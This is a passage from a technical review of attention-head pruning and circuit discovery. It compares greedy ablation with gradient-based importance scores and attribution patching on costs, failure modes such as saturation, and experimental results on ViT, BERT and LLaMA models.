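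*HydraHead* treats the ranking as exploratory and confirms the selection by switching off all the chosen heads together. *MechRL* (2026) does the same with circuits made of connections, and also replaces each circuit with a random one of the same size, which should fail at the task. Switching off the circuit is a poor test when the circuit is large. Gabetni and colleagues keep 96 heads, two-thirds of those in ViT-B/16, and removing almost any set of that size would probably ruin the model.

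### Consistent circuits that aren't specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity on a larger scale, with five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, from addition to science questions. For each example, they used two gradient-based methods to find the most important 10% of the model's components (attention heads and MLP blocks). They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the task's examples.

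The circuits were consistent across examples. For the median combination of model and task, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single example with one method and 78.4% with the other. For most tasks, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. But on a task that asked the models to evaluate logical expressions, it did little more damage than the random set, even though the same components recurred. Repeated selection therefore doesn't prove that a component is needed.

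The circuits were also far from task-specific. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

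These figures don't transfer directly to greedy head ablation, because MLP blocks made up much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks under one method, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the remaining three, all heads, sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in language models and has little to do with any particular task. A greedy search leaves every MLP block on, so its circuits could be more task-specific than these. But it would still keep general-purpose heads for any task that needs them, and a reader couldn't recognise them from one task's ranking. Running the search on an unrelated task and comparing the heads that remain would help to identify them.

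### Whether the result is a circuit

The surviving heads are not a circuit in the usual sense, because the search tests no connections and leaves every MLP on. Leaving out the connections is partly a matter of convention. Li and Subramani also define a circuit by its components and include the connections between them. *MIB* counts a component as all its outgoing connections so that it can compare the size of circuits defined by components with those defined by connections, and by that standard a list of heads can be a circuit, though a large one.

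The MLPs make the circuit larger still. After Gabetni and colleagues remove 48 heads from ViT-B/16, 89% of its parameters remain. Researchers usually look for a small part of the network that can explain a behaviour, and a part this large explains little by itself.

A further test asks whether the circuit responds to damage as the full model does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists three common criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A faithful circuit performs like the full model. A minimal circuit has no component that is useless in every situation. For a circuit C in a model M to be complete, the difference

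$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

has to be small for every set K of the circuit's components, where F is the score and the backslash means "without".

The invented four-head model shows how greedy ablation can fail this test. After two removals, B and D remain and score 90, the same as the intact model, so the circuit is faithful. It is also minimal, since removing B lowers the score to 45 and removing D lowers it to 79. But the full model still scores 88 without B, because A takes over. The circuit is badly incomplete, since without B it scores 43 points lower than the full model does. Anyone using it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model depends on B.

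A circuit can also differ from the full model by performing better. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) measures faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and treats a value above 1 as a sign that the circuit lacks connections that work against the task. A greedy circuit can score above 1 for the same reason.

Even a complete list of heads would not explain what each one computes. Kadem and Zheng describe a 48-head translation model that researchers pruned repeatedly, remeasuring the remaining heads each time, until 21% of the attention parameters were left. The pruning worked without requiring anyone to understand the individual heads. Some heads with readable attention patterns were dispensable, while some critical heads had patterns that were hard to interpret. The heads may also be less stable than the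 algorithm they implement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work that followed circuits in the Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens of training, during which individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

The best argument for the method is that researchers can test what a set of heads preserves without explaining how the heads work. For example, anyone with the model can check the claim that "these 96 heads, with all the MLPs, classify 73% of new ImageNet images correctly." A researcher can strengthen the claim by comparing the set with random sets of the same size, testing a second task and repeating the search. The list can also be a starting point for finding out what the heads do, as long as the researcher goes back to the intact model to look for duplicates that the search removed.

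## The cost in forward passes

Greedy search tries ablating every remaining head in every round, so the number of forward passes grows with both the number of heads in the model and the number to remove. Repeating the search on new examples is a good test of its ranking of heads, but it doubles an already large number of passes.

### Counting evaluations

In a model with N heads, round 1 takes N evaluations, round 2 takes N − 1, and round B takes N − B + 1. The total is

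$$E(N, B) = N + (N-1) + \dots + (N-B+1) = BN - \frac{B(B-1)}{2}$$

A full ranking removes every head, so B = N and the total is N(N + 1)/2. The first four rows below use the budgets of Gabetni and colleagues. The last row shows the total for LLaMA2-7B if the loop removed 256 heads, the number that Wang and colleagues selected with their own method, which takes less compute.

| Model and task | Heads (N) | Removed (B) | Evaluations | Full ranking |
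|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 144 | 24 | 3,180 | 10,440 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 144 | 48 | 5,784 | 10,440 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 144 | 72 | 7,812 | 10,440 |
| OpenCLIP, both encoders | 240 | 24 | 5,484 | 28,920 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1,024 | 256 | 229,504 | 524,800 |

The early rounds require the most evaluations, so removing a third of ViT-B/16's heads takes 55% of the evaluations needed for a full ranking. Doubling both N and B roughly quadruples the number of evaluations.

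A forward pass is one run of the model on one example. Each evaluation needs a forward pass for every scoring example, so the total is the number of evaluations times the number of examples. With the 64 examples per dataset that Wang and colleagues used, a full ranking of LLaMA2-7B's heads would take about 33.6 million forward passes. Each pass needs roughly two operations per parameter for each word fragment, or about 1.4 trillion for a 100-fragment example. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the full ranking would take about 33 hours, and removing 256 heads would take about 14 hours.

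The image models are much smaller. Removing 48 heads from ViT-B/16 takes 5.8 million forward passes if each trial scores 500 ordinary and 500 OOD images. Gabetni and colleagues measured 6.15 milliseconds for a batch of four images in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. At that speed the search would take about two and a half hours, and larger batches would probably shorten it. Their pseudocode computes both accuracy and AUROC in every trial, whichever score the search uses. A search that uses only accuracy could skip the OOD images, which would halve the number of forward passes in this example.

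For a very small circuit, adding heads takes far fewer evaluations than removing them. Growing a circuit to 10 of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads takes 10,195 evaluations, while removing the other 1,014 takes 524,745. However, the two searches can return different circuits, and the first heads to add are hard to choose if no head has much effect by itself.

### What the alternatives cost

One-shot ablation ranking and layer-conditioned search both test each head once, so each method takes N evaluations. On LLaMA2-7B, that is 1,024 evaluations, or 65,536 forward passes with 64 examples, which would take less than four minutes at the speed assumed above.

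Gradient-based importance scores need even less compute. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass performs two of similar size, one for the derivatives of the layer's inputs and one for those of its weights. A forward and a backward pass together therefore take about as much compute as three forward passes, however many heads the model has. The backward pass also needs more memory, because it reuses intermediate results from the forward pass that an ablation trial can discard.

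This table gives the cost for each scoring example, in forward passes or their equivalent.

| Method | ViT-B/16 (144 heads) | LLaMA2-7B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores, computed once | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient scores, recomputed for each layer | 36 | 96 |
| Gradient scores, recomputed after every removal | 432 | 3,072 |
| One-shot ablation ranking | 144 | 1,024 |
| Layer-conditioned search | 144 | 1,024 |
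| Greedy ablation, full ranking | 10,440 | 524,800 |

Gabetni and colleagues recompute their gradient scores after pruning each layer, as in the second row. Even if the gradients are recomputed after every removal, greedy ablation takes (N + 1)/6 times as much compute as a full gradient ranking, which is a factor of 24 for ViT-B/16 and 171 for LLaMA2-7B. That gradient ranking takes three times as much compute as a one-shot ablation ranking.

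Timings for edge searches show a similar gap. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on GPT-2 Small with one H100 GPU, using 200 examples of the task in which Ann gives the apple to Tom. ACDC, which ablates edges one by one, took 18,783 seconds, or more than five hours. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients, took 21 seconds. When both methods had removed 96.6% of the edges, the edge attribution patching circuit was much less faithful, with a KL divergence from the full model of 3.47, compared with 0.92 for the ACDC circuit.

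Bhaskar and colleagues' own method found a better circuit than the slowest method did, though. It learns masks for all the edges together by gradient descent, and it reached a divergence of 0.25 in 2,756 seconds.

These times don't apply directly to heads, because GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges but only 144 heads. A full greedy ranking of the heads takes about a third as many trials as one ACDC sweep. Running the greedy loop over the edges would take about 512 million evaluations, so it makes sense that ACDC tries each edge only once.

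### Savings that keep the same scores

Switching off a head in layer 9 can't change anything in layers 1 to 8, so a program can run the current model once at the start of each round, store the input to every layer, and begin each trial at the layer that contains the head being tested. In a 12-layer model, a trial then runs anywhere from one layer, for a head in the last layer, to all 12, for a head in the first. If every layer has the same number of heads left, the average is 6.5 layers, or 13/24 of the model. The 5,784 trials for ViT-B/16 would then take about as much compute as 3,133 full evaluations, plus 48 more to refresh the stored values.

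Storing these values for 1,000 images would take about 3.6 GB in a 16-bit format. To avoid this, the program can take one batch of images at a time, try every head on it, and discard the stored values before loading the next batch.

With CLIP, the program can skip more forward passes because the image and text encoders run separately until the final comparison. Ablating an image head doesn't change the text vectors, so the program can reuse them. When it ablates a text head, it can reuse the image vectors and re-encode only the class descriptions, which for ImageNet are 1,000 short phrases such as "A photo of a dog."

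Running trials in parallel shortens the search without reducing the total computation. Trials in the same round don't depend on each other, so eight GPUs can each test an eighth of the heads. Removing 48 heads from ViT-B/16 then takes as long as 744 evaluations in sequence, which cuts the two and a half hours estimated above to about 19 minutes. The rounds have to run in order, so even with a GPU for every head, the search would take as long as 48 evaluations. The program needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, or the ranking could depend on which GPU finishes first.

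### Shortcuts that can change the result

Using fewer scoring examples is the easiest way to reduce the number of forward passes, but it makes close comparisons less reliable. Suppose that for 2% of the images, exactly one of two candidates gives the right answer. With n images, the gap between their accuracies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.02/n}$, so going from 500 images to 125 cuts the forward passes to a quarter but doubles the standard error, from 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

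More data isn't always worth the extra time. When Bhaskar and colleagues doubled ACDC's examples to 400, the running time rose to 40,759 seconds, but the divergence fell only from 0.92 to 0.88.

A compromise is to screen the heads on a small sample and use the full set only for the promising ones. For example, a first round could test all 144 heads on 100 images, then test the best 20 on another 400. This takes 22,400 forward passes instead of 72,000. Screening fails if noise in the small sample eliminates the head that scores best on the full set.

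Removing several heads per round saves more evaluations. With four removals in each of 12 rounds, ViT-B/16 needs 144 + 140 + … + 100 = 1,464 evaluations, about a quarter of the original number. However, a single round can then remove two heads that duplicate each other. In the invented model with heads A, B, C and D, removing C first and then two heads together would remove both A and B, and the score would fall to 45. One extra evaluation after each round would detect this, and the program could then restore the heads and remove them one at a time.

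Musat and colleagues remove one candidate at a time but often end a round early. Their search tries the remaining candidates in random order and accepts the first whose removal leaves the loss no more than 1% above its current value. If no candidate passes, the round ends as usual.

The saving depends on how many candidates can be removed. In one model, the search started from a description with 1,428 directions and kept seven. Removing the other 1,421 would take about 1.02 million evaluations if the search measured every candidate in every round, but only 1,421 if it accepted the first candidate every time. The actual number is between the two, and the search finished within minutes on one GPU.

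This shortcut avoids removing both heads in a duplicate pair, since the search measures the second again after removing the first. But small losses can build up. If each of 48 removals raised the loss by the full 1%, the total rise would be 61%. The order of removal also no longer ranks the heads, because a head removed early is only one that came up early in a random order and whose removal raised the loss only slightly.

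The program can also shorten a round by using old measurements as lower bounds. It sorts the heads by the performance drop last measured for removing each one, then remeasures the head with the smallest drop. If that head's new drop is still below every other head's old drop, the program removes it without measuring the rest. In the invented model, this removes the same three heads with seven evaluations instead of nine.

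The method is safe only if the drop in score from removing a head never shrinks as other heads are removed. Redundant heads meet this condition, because removing one makes the other matter more. Heads that form a chain violate it. If a chain of two heads contributes 20 points, removing the second head after the first loses nothing more, but its old measurement still shows a drop of 20. The program would then remove every head with an apparent drop below 20 before measuring the second head again. Measuring all the heads again every few rounds would limit this error.

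A researcher can also restrict the search to certain layers or heads. Searching 8 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers leaves 256 candidates, and ranking them all takes 32,896 evaluations, about a sixteenth as many as for the whole model. But the search can't remove useless heads outside those layers, and with a large budget it would strip the chosen layers while leaving the others intact.

Using gradient scores to exclude heads that look essential leaves the candidates more widely spread. With 48 of ViT-B/16's heads protected this way, removing another 48 would take 3,480 evaluations instead of 5,784. But any head that the gradient wrongly rates as essential stays in the circuit, because it is never ablated.

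### Search time and running time

Someone pruning a model runs the search once, and the smaller model then saves time on every input. When Gabetni and colleagues rebuilt ViT-B/16 without 48 heads, the time for a batch of four images in bfloat16 fell from 6.15 to 3.52 milliseconds. At that rate, the time saved would equal the length of the hypothetical two-and-a-half-hour search after about 13.5 million images. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smaller model saves only 0.75 milliseconds per batch, so it would need to process about 47 million images to save the same amount of time.

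Retraining can take more compute than the search. Gabetni and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned ImageNet models for 120,000 steps. If each step used 64 images, fine-tuning would take about as much compute as 23 million forward passes, four times as much as the hypothetical search.

Gabetni and colleagues use the pruned models to replace a deep ensemble, so that ensemble is a better comparison for their purpose. In bfloat16, three separate full models took 69.06 seconds for the test run, while three pruned models merged into one network took 24.55 seconds, only slightly longer than a single full model. They attribute this speed to GPU hardware designed for 16-bit arithmetic and to FlashAttention, a fast routine for computing attention. In 32-bit arithmetic, most of the advantage disappears, as the merged network took 82.37 seconds and the deep ensemble took 94.36.

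These running times depend little on how the pruner chose the heads. Gabetni and colleagues' gradient-pruned ViT-B/16 has the same number of parameters as the greedily pruned one, and its test run took 13.18 seconds, within 0.02 seconds of the greedy model's time. The extra computation in a greedy search is therefore worthwhile only if the search finds a better set of heads than gradient scores do.

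## How gradient-based head importance scores work

Gradient scores use the slope of the loss in the intact model to predict the effect of removing a head. The prediction assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the head is off.

### The slope of a gate

The switch $\xi_h$ that Michel and colleagues put on each head is either 0 or 1. To differentiate the loss with respect to it, we let it take any value in between, which turns the switch into a gate. The head then adds $\xi_h a_h$ to the layer's output, where $a_h = Z_h W_O^{(h)}$ is its usual term. Let $L(\xi_h)$ be the loss on one example with every other gate at 1. Taylor's theorem gives the loss with the gate closed:

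$$L(0) = L(1) - L'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2} L''(c)$$

for some c between 0 and 1. Dropping the last term leaves the first-order estimate:

$$L(0) - L(1) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h = 1}$$

If the slope is −0.3, for example, the estimate is that removing the head raises the loss by 0.3.

By the chain rule, the slope is the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, summed over positions t:

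$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_t a_{h,t} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{h,t}}$$

All heads in a layer add to the same sum, so they share the same gradient vector at each position. Their slopes differ only because their outputs differ in direction and length. Backpropagation computes the gradient vector anyway, so one backward pass gives the slopes for every head in the model.

The importance score of Michel and colleagues is the average size of this slope over examples x:

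$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The head importance score is equivalent to one that Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* to remove channels from image networks.

### What the absolute value does

Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial because, without it, opposite slopes on different examples cancel out. A head with a slope of −0.4 on half the examples and +0.4 on the other half has an average slope of zero but an importance score of 0.4.

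However, the absolute value also hides whether a head helps or harms. A head with a slope of −0.3 on every example and one with a slope of +0.3 both score 0.3, although removing the first should raise the loss and removing the second should lower it. Removing each head and measuring the loss distinguishes them, and the greedy loop would remove the harmful head early. Michel and colleagues found such harmful heads in their translation model.

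Ignoring the sign can still be reasonable for pruning. Molchanov and colleagues compared ranking measured removals by the signed change in loss with ranking them by its absolute size, and report that pruning by absolute size gave better accuracy. One possible reason is that removing a head may lower the loss on a small sample by chance.

### Why the signed average is close to zero

A trained model has another reason to need the absolute value. The gate multiplies the head's slice of $W_O$, so closing it slightly has the same effect as shrinking all those weights by the same proportion. The slope of the gate is therefore the sum of each weight times its gradient:

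$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_{i,j} W_{O,ij}^{(h)} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{O,ij}^{(h)}}$$

At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient of every weight is zero. The average slope of the loss with respect to the scale of a head's output must then also be zero, however useful the head is. If scaling the output up or down slightly would lower the loss, training could have made the same change by rescaling the head's weights.

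The same identity holds in convolutional networks. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) proves that a first-order score on a channel's scale and shift equals the sum of weight times gradient over the next layer's weights for that channel. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues found that such sums correlated very weakly with measured importance when they covered many weights. They attribute this to average gradients approaching zero as training converges.

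Training rarely ends at an exact minimum. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients were rare in its convolutional networks, and that keeping the first-order term significantly improved pruning. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also keeps the gradients away from zero. If the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$, the gradient of the unpenalised loss at the minimum of the penalised loss is $-\lambda W$, and the estimated increase in loss from removing a head is $\lambda \|W_O^{(h)}\|^2$. A signed ranking would then order heads only by the size of their output weights.

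Individual examples still have nonzero slopes when the average slope is zero. If the slopes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8σ. For a fully trained model, Michel and colleagues' score therefore mainly reflects how much a head's slope varies between examples.

### The Taylor score in Hydra Ensembles

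Gabetni and colleagues use a different gradient score, which they base on the 2019 work by Molchanov and colleagues. They run the model on a small calibration set and multiply each query, key and value weight by its gradient G. The score is the average size of these products over the head's three slices:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{P \in \{Q,K,V\}} \frac{1}{64 \times 768} \sum_{(r,c) \in h} \left| W_{P,rc} \, G_{P,rc} \right|$$

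The pruning procedure goes through the layers in order. In each layer, it removes a fixed number of the lowest-scoring heads, rebuilds the layer without them and recomputes the gradients before moving on. In ViT-B/16, it usually removes 48 heads in total, four from each of the 12 layers.

The fixed quota avoids comparing scores between layers, where their scale can differ. In OpenCLIP, scores were higher in the image encoder than in the text encoder in all but the first three layers. Gabetni and colleagues considered the two encoders' scores incomparable and used the Taylor score to prune only the image encoder. Michel and colleagues correct for scale by dividing each head's score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. This lets them rank heads across the whole model, but it also makes a layer of useless heads look as important as a layer of essential ones. The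 greedy loop doesn't need a quota or normalisation, because it measures every removal by its effect on the same final score.

The Taylor score has no term for $W_O$, the matrix that the greedy search edits to switch a head off. $W_O$ affects the score only indirectly, because the gradients for the queries, keys and values pass back through it. If a head's slice of $W_O$ were zero, all three gradients would be zero, and so would the head's score.

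The score doesn't estimate the change in loss from removing the head. The value slice comes closest, because scaling a head's value weights and biases has the same effect as scaling its gate, so the signed sum of their weight-gradient products equals the slope of the loss with respect to the gate. But the score takes the absolute value of each product before summing, which breaks this equality. For example, products of +3 and −3 add nothing to the slope but add 6 to the sum of absolute values. The query and key slices correspond less closely to removing the head, because zeroing a head's query weights doesn't switch it off.

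The placement of the absolute value also matters. Michel and colleagues apply it to each example before averaging. In the Taylor score, it applies to each weight's gradient, which a program would normally average over a batch first. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the average gradients would be zero over the full training set, so the Taylor scores would come entirely from how the calibration set happened to differ from the training set.

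### When the slope misjudges a removal

The first-order estimate ignores curvature, and a full removal can take the model a long way from the point where it measured the slope. This invented example shows how much that can matter. A two-class classifier's margin m is its score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one. It answers correctly if m is above zero, and its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. The model has two inputs and two heads of interest:

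- On an easy input, the margin is 5. Head A contributes 6 of this, so removing it leaves a margin of −1.
- On a harder input, the margin is 1. Head B contributes 0.8, so removing it leaves a margin of 0.2.

Head A affects only the easy input, and head B affects only the harder one. The slope for A is only −0.040, because the model is so confident on the easy input that a slight change barely affects the loss. The slope for B is −0.215. Averaged over both inputs, the estimated rise in loss is 0.020 for A and 0.108 for B, so pruning by gradient score removes A first.

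The measured rises are 0.653 for A and 0.142 for B. Removing A also makes the model wrong on the easy input, which cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, while removing B changes neither answer. The gradient score ranks the heads in the wrong order because the loss is saturated (nearly flat) around the intact model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that all methods that use only local slopes are vulnerable to saturation.

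Redundancy makes the problem worse. Suppose A has an exact duplicate, which raises the margin on the easy input to 11. The average estimate for each copy falls to 0.00005. A gradient method and the greedy loop would both correctly remove one copy first, since this raises the average loss by only 0.003.

The two methods remove different heads next. If the gradient method recomputes its scores, its estimate for the remaining copy rises 400-fold to 0.020. That is still below B's 0.108, so it removes the remaining copy too, and the model gets the easy input wrong. The greedy loop measures 0.653 for the remaining copy and 0.142 for B, so it removes B. Recomputing the gradients accounts for the change in the model, but each new estimate still extrapolates from a local slope.

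The softmax inside an attention head can also saturate. When a head splits its attention between two positions, the slope of one position's attention weight p with respect to the difference between their comparison scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when attention is evenly split but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A head that attends almost entirely to one position can therefore have very small query and key gradients, which lowers two of the three parts of Gabetni and colleagues' Taylor score. The slope of the head's gate doesn't have this problem because the gate acts after the softmax, but it can still be misleading if removing the head would shift the attention of later heads.

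### A loss in place of accuracy

Accuracy and AUROC don't have useful gradients, so gradient-based scores use a differentiable loss instead, usually the cross-entropy used to train the classifier. The ranking therefore measures each head's importance to the loss, which can differ from its importance to accuracy. In the example, removing B raises the loss without changing any answers.

For OOD detection, a researcher could replace the yes-or-no comparison in AUROC with a smooth one, such as

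$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c(x_i) - c(u_j))/\tau}}$$

where $c(x_i)$ and $c(u_j)$ are the model's confidences on an ordinary and an unfamiliar input. A small τ brings this closer to the true AUROC but makes its slope flat for most pairs. Gabetni and colleagues avoid the issue by recommending Taylor pruning when no data for measuring uncertainty is available, and greedy search when it is.

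Some losses also make every gradient zero. The KL divergence that ACDC uses does this because it is at its minimum in the intact model. For this reason, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses task-specific measures, such as the difference between the scores for a right and a wrong answer.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt. If a component's output is $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the loss is

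$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Setting $a'$ to zero gives the gate estimate. Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass to score every component.

Syed and colleagues applied gradient-based scoring to edges, the connections between components. They score each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input, then keep the edges with the largest scores. The scores were often poor estimates of the measured effects, explaining only 27% of the variance on a small model that completes Python documentation. The researchers suggest using the method to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

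*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies a saturated attention softmax as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Its fix recomputes the softmax exactly with the new queries or keys, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other reason is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose a head's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.95, so its total effect is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by about 5%, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

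### Using curvature or several slopes

Adding the second-order term to the gate estimate gives $-L'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(1)$. Integrated gradients instead averages the slopes at several points between removing the component and leaving its output unchanged. The table shows both estimates for heads A and B in the first version of the example, without the duplicate. The integrated gradients estimates use evenly spaced gate values ending at 1.

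| Estimated rise in average loss | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| One slope | 0.020 | 0.108 |
| One slope and curvature | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| Average of 5 slopes | 0.447 | 0.135 |
| Average of 20 slopes | 0.600 | 0.141 |
| Measured removal | 0.653 | 0.142 |

Curvature at the starting point improves both estimates but leaves the heads in the wrong order. Five slopes are enough to correct it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, also use the second-order term to flag unreliable estimates. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate, and treat a ratio around 1 as a sign that the error could be as large as the estimate. In the example, the ratio is 3.0 for A and 0.29 for B, so this check would correctly flag A. They then correct only the flagged components, so they don't have to compute a correction for every one.

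Zhang and Wang also found that most of the curvature comes from the network after the component. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections that account only for a component's own nonlinearity therefore miss most of the error. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path into steps and apply a second-order correction at each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

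With enough steps, integrating the slope of the loss with respect to one head's gate (integrated gradients) gives the exact effect of removing that head, since the integral of a slope is the total change. But each step needs a forward and a backward pass, while removing the head and measuring the loss needs only one forward pass. Integrated gradients can therefore save computation only if many components share an integration path.

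Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scale the attention weights of all the heads in a layer together from zero to their normal values in 20 steps, and average the gradients of the correct answer's probability along the way. Multiplying this average by the attention weights gives a score for each connection between two words. A head's importance is its largest connection score in each example, averaged over 200 examples. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT was about 60% accurate with only the highest-scoring tenth of its heads, compared with about 40% when the heads were chosen by the standard Taylor score.

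Scores computed along a shared path measure something different from the effect of removing a single head, because each head's slope depends on how far the path has turned down the others. Scoring a head by its largest connection score also ignores harmful connections within that head. Although the heads in a layer share a path, scoring all 12 layers of BERT-base takes 240 forward and backward passes per example, which is more computation than removing each of its 144 heads once.

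*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses one path for the whole model. It blends the corrupted prompt's word vectors into the clean prompt's over five steps and averages the gradients for every edge across those steps. The gradient of the KL divergence isn't zero on a blended prompt, so the method can use that measure. On several tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour better than those from ordinary edge attribution patching.

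*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether errors measured on some components or prompts can help correct the estimates for others. It warns that even if the estimates of separate effects have low error, the circuit may still not be faithful when the interventions are made together.

### Greedy-Gnorm

*Greedy-Gnorm*, from February 2026, addresses the dependence between heads by recomputing gradients after every removal. It doesn't use the loss or the weights in its score. Instead, it takes the length of the model's output vector, $\|F(x)\|$, and measures the size of its gradient with respect to each head's query, key and value weights. It averages each size over the calibration examples and multiplies the three averages:

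$$s_h = \prod_{P \in \{Q,K,V\}} \mathbb{E}_x \left\| \frac{\partial \|F(x)\|}{\partial W_P^{(h)}} \right\|$$

Each round removes the head with the lowest score.

Scores based on the output's length need no labels. Training doesn't minimise this length, so there is no particular reason to expect its gradients to vanish at the end of training. But a long output vector can be incorrect, so the score can't distinguish a head that supports the right answer from one that supports a wrong answer. Without the weights, the score also isn't a first-order estimate of the effect of removing a head.

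Multiplying the three sizes makes the score particularly sensitive to saturated attention. In the two-position example, moving from evenly split attention to a weight of 0.99 shrinks the query and key gradients by about 25 times each, if nothing else changes. The product then falls by a factor of more than 600. The method could therefore remove a head because it attends almost entirely to one position.

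The paper reports tests of the method on four language models, each with its own classification task. The numbers of removed heads below are calculated from the paper's parameter counts.

| Model | Task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| ALBERT | Inference between sentences | 3 of 12 | 84.48% | 77.76% |
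| RoBERTa | Tweet sentiment | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Language identification | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |

ALBERT reuses the same 12 heads in all 12 layers, so removing three of them disables three heads in every layer, or 36 in total. In BERT, the 27 remaining heads were enough for 90% accuracy, but the whole model shrank by only 22.5% because most of its parameters are outside the attention heads.

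*Greedy-Gnorm* generally kept accuracy higher than removing heads at random or by attention entropy, a ranking that treats heads with more concentrated attention as more important. Accuracy collapsed quickly when the highest-scoring heads were removed first, so the scores carry information about which heads the models need.

The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from recomputing the scores, because the entropy ranking uses a different score from *Greedy-Gnorm* and is also never updated. The paper shows that removing one head changes the gradients in other layers, but gradients can change without altering the order of the heads. Testing a version that computes the same gradient scores only once would separate the two effects.

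## Greedy ablation and gradient scores compared in experiments

Gabetni and colleagues pruned the same trained models with greedy ablation and with their Taylor score. With each method, they removed 48 of ViT-B/16's 144 heads for ImageNet, 24 for CIFAR-100, and 72 of BERT's 144 for SST-2. The greedy circuits compared here were selected for the combined score.

### Before retraining

Results measured immediately after pruning best reflect the choice of heads, because no later training has repaired a bad choice. The table reports OOD detection separately for near-OOD data, which resembles the training data, and far-OOD data, which doesn't. For example, for SST-2's film reviews, the near-OOD sets are Yelp and Amazon reviews, and the far-OOD sets include news articles and trivia questions.

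| Data | Model | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Intact | 80.67% | 77.96% | 90.84% |
| | Taylor | 66.46% | 68.14% | 85.96% |
| | Greedy | 73.61% | 73.81% | 89.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intact | 92.15% | 89.63% | 84.41% |
| | Taylor | 86.52% | 86.52% | 86.93% |
| | Greedy | 91.15% | 87.39% | 86.64% |
| SST-2 | Intact | 92.55% | 59.45% | 74.45% |
| | Taylor | 90.60% | 58.05% | 73.18% |
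| | Greedy | 91.74% | 71.95% | 79.07% |

(The paper's own table of these results repeats the overall average, 70.16%, in both AUROC columns for the intact BERT. The two figures here come from its more detailed results.)

Greedy ablation kept accuracy higher than Taylor pruning did on all three datasets. It lost 7.1 points on ImageNet, compared with 14.2 for Taylor pruning, and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6. Both gaps are far too large to come from the choice of test images. The SST-2 gap is much weaker evidence, because the test set has only 872 sentences and the greedy model got ten more of them right. If exactly one of the two models was right on 5% of the sentences, the standard error of that difference would be between six and seven sentences.

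Models pruned by greedy ablation also detected unfamiliar inputs better than Taylor-pruned models in five of the six comparisons. The exception was far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where Taylor pruning led by 0.3 points and both pruned models beat the intact one.

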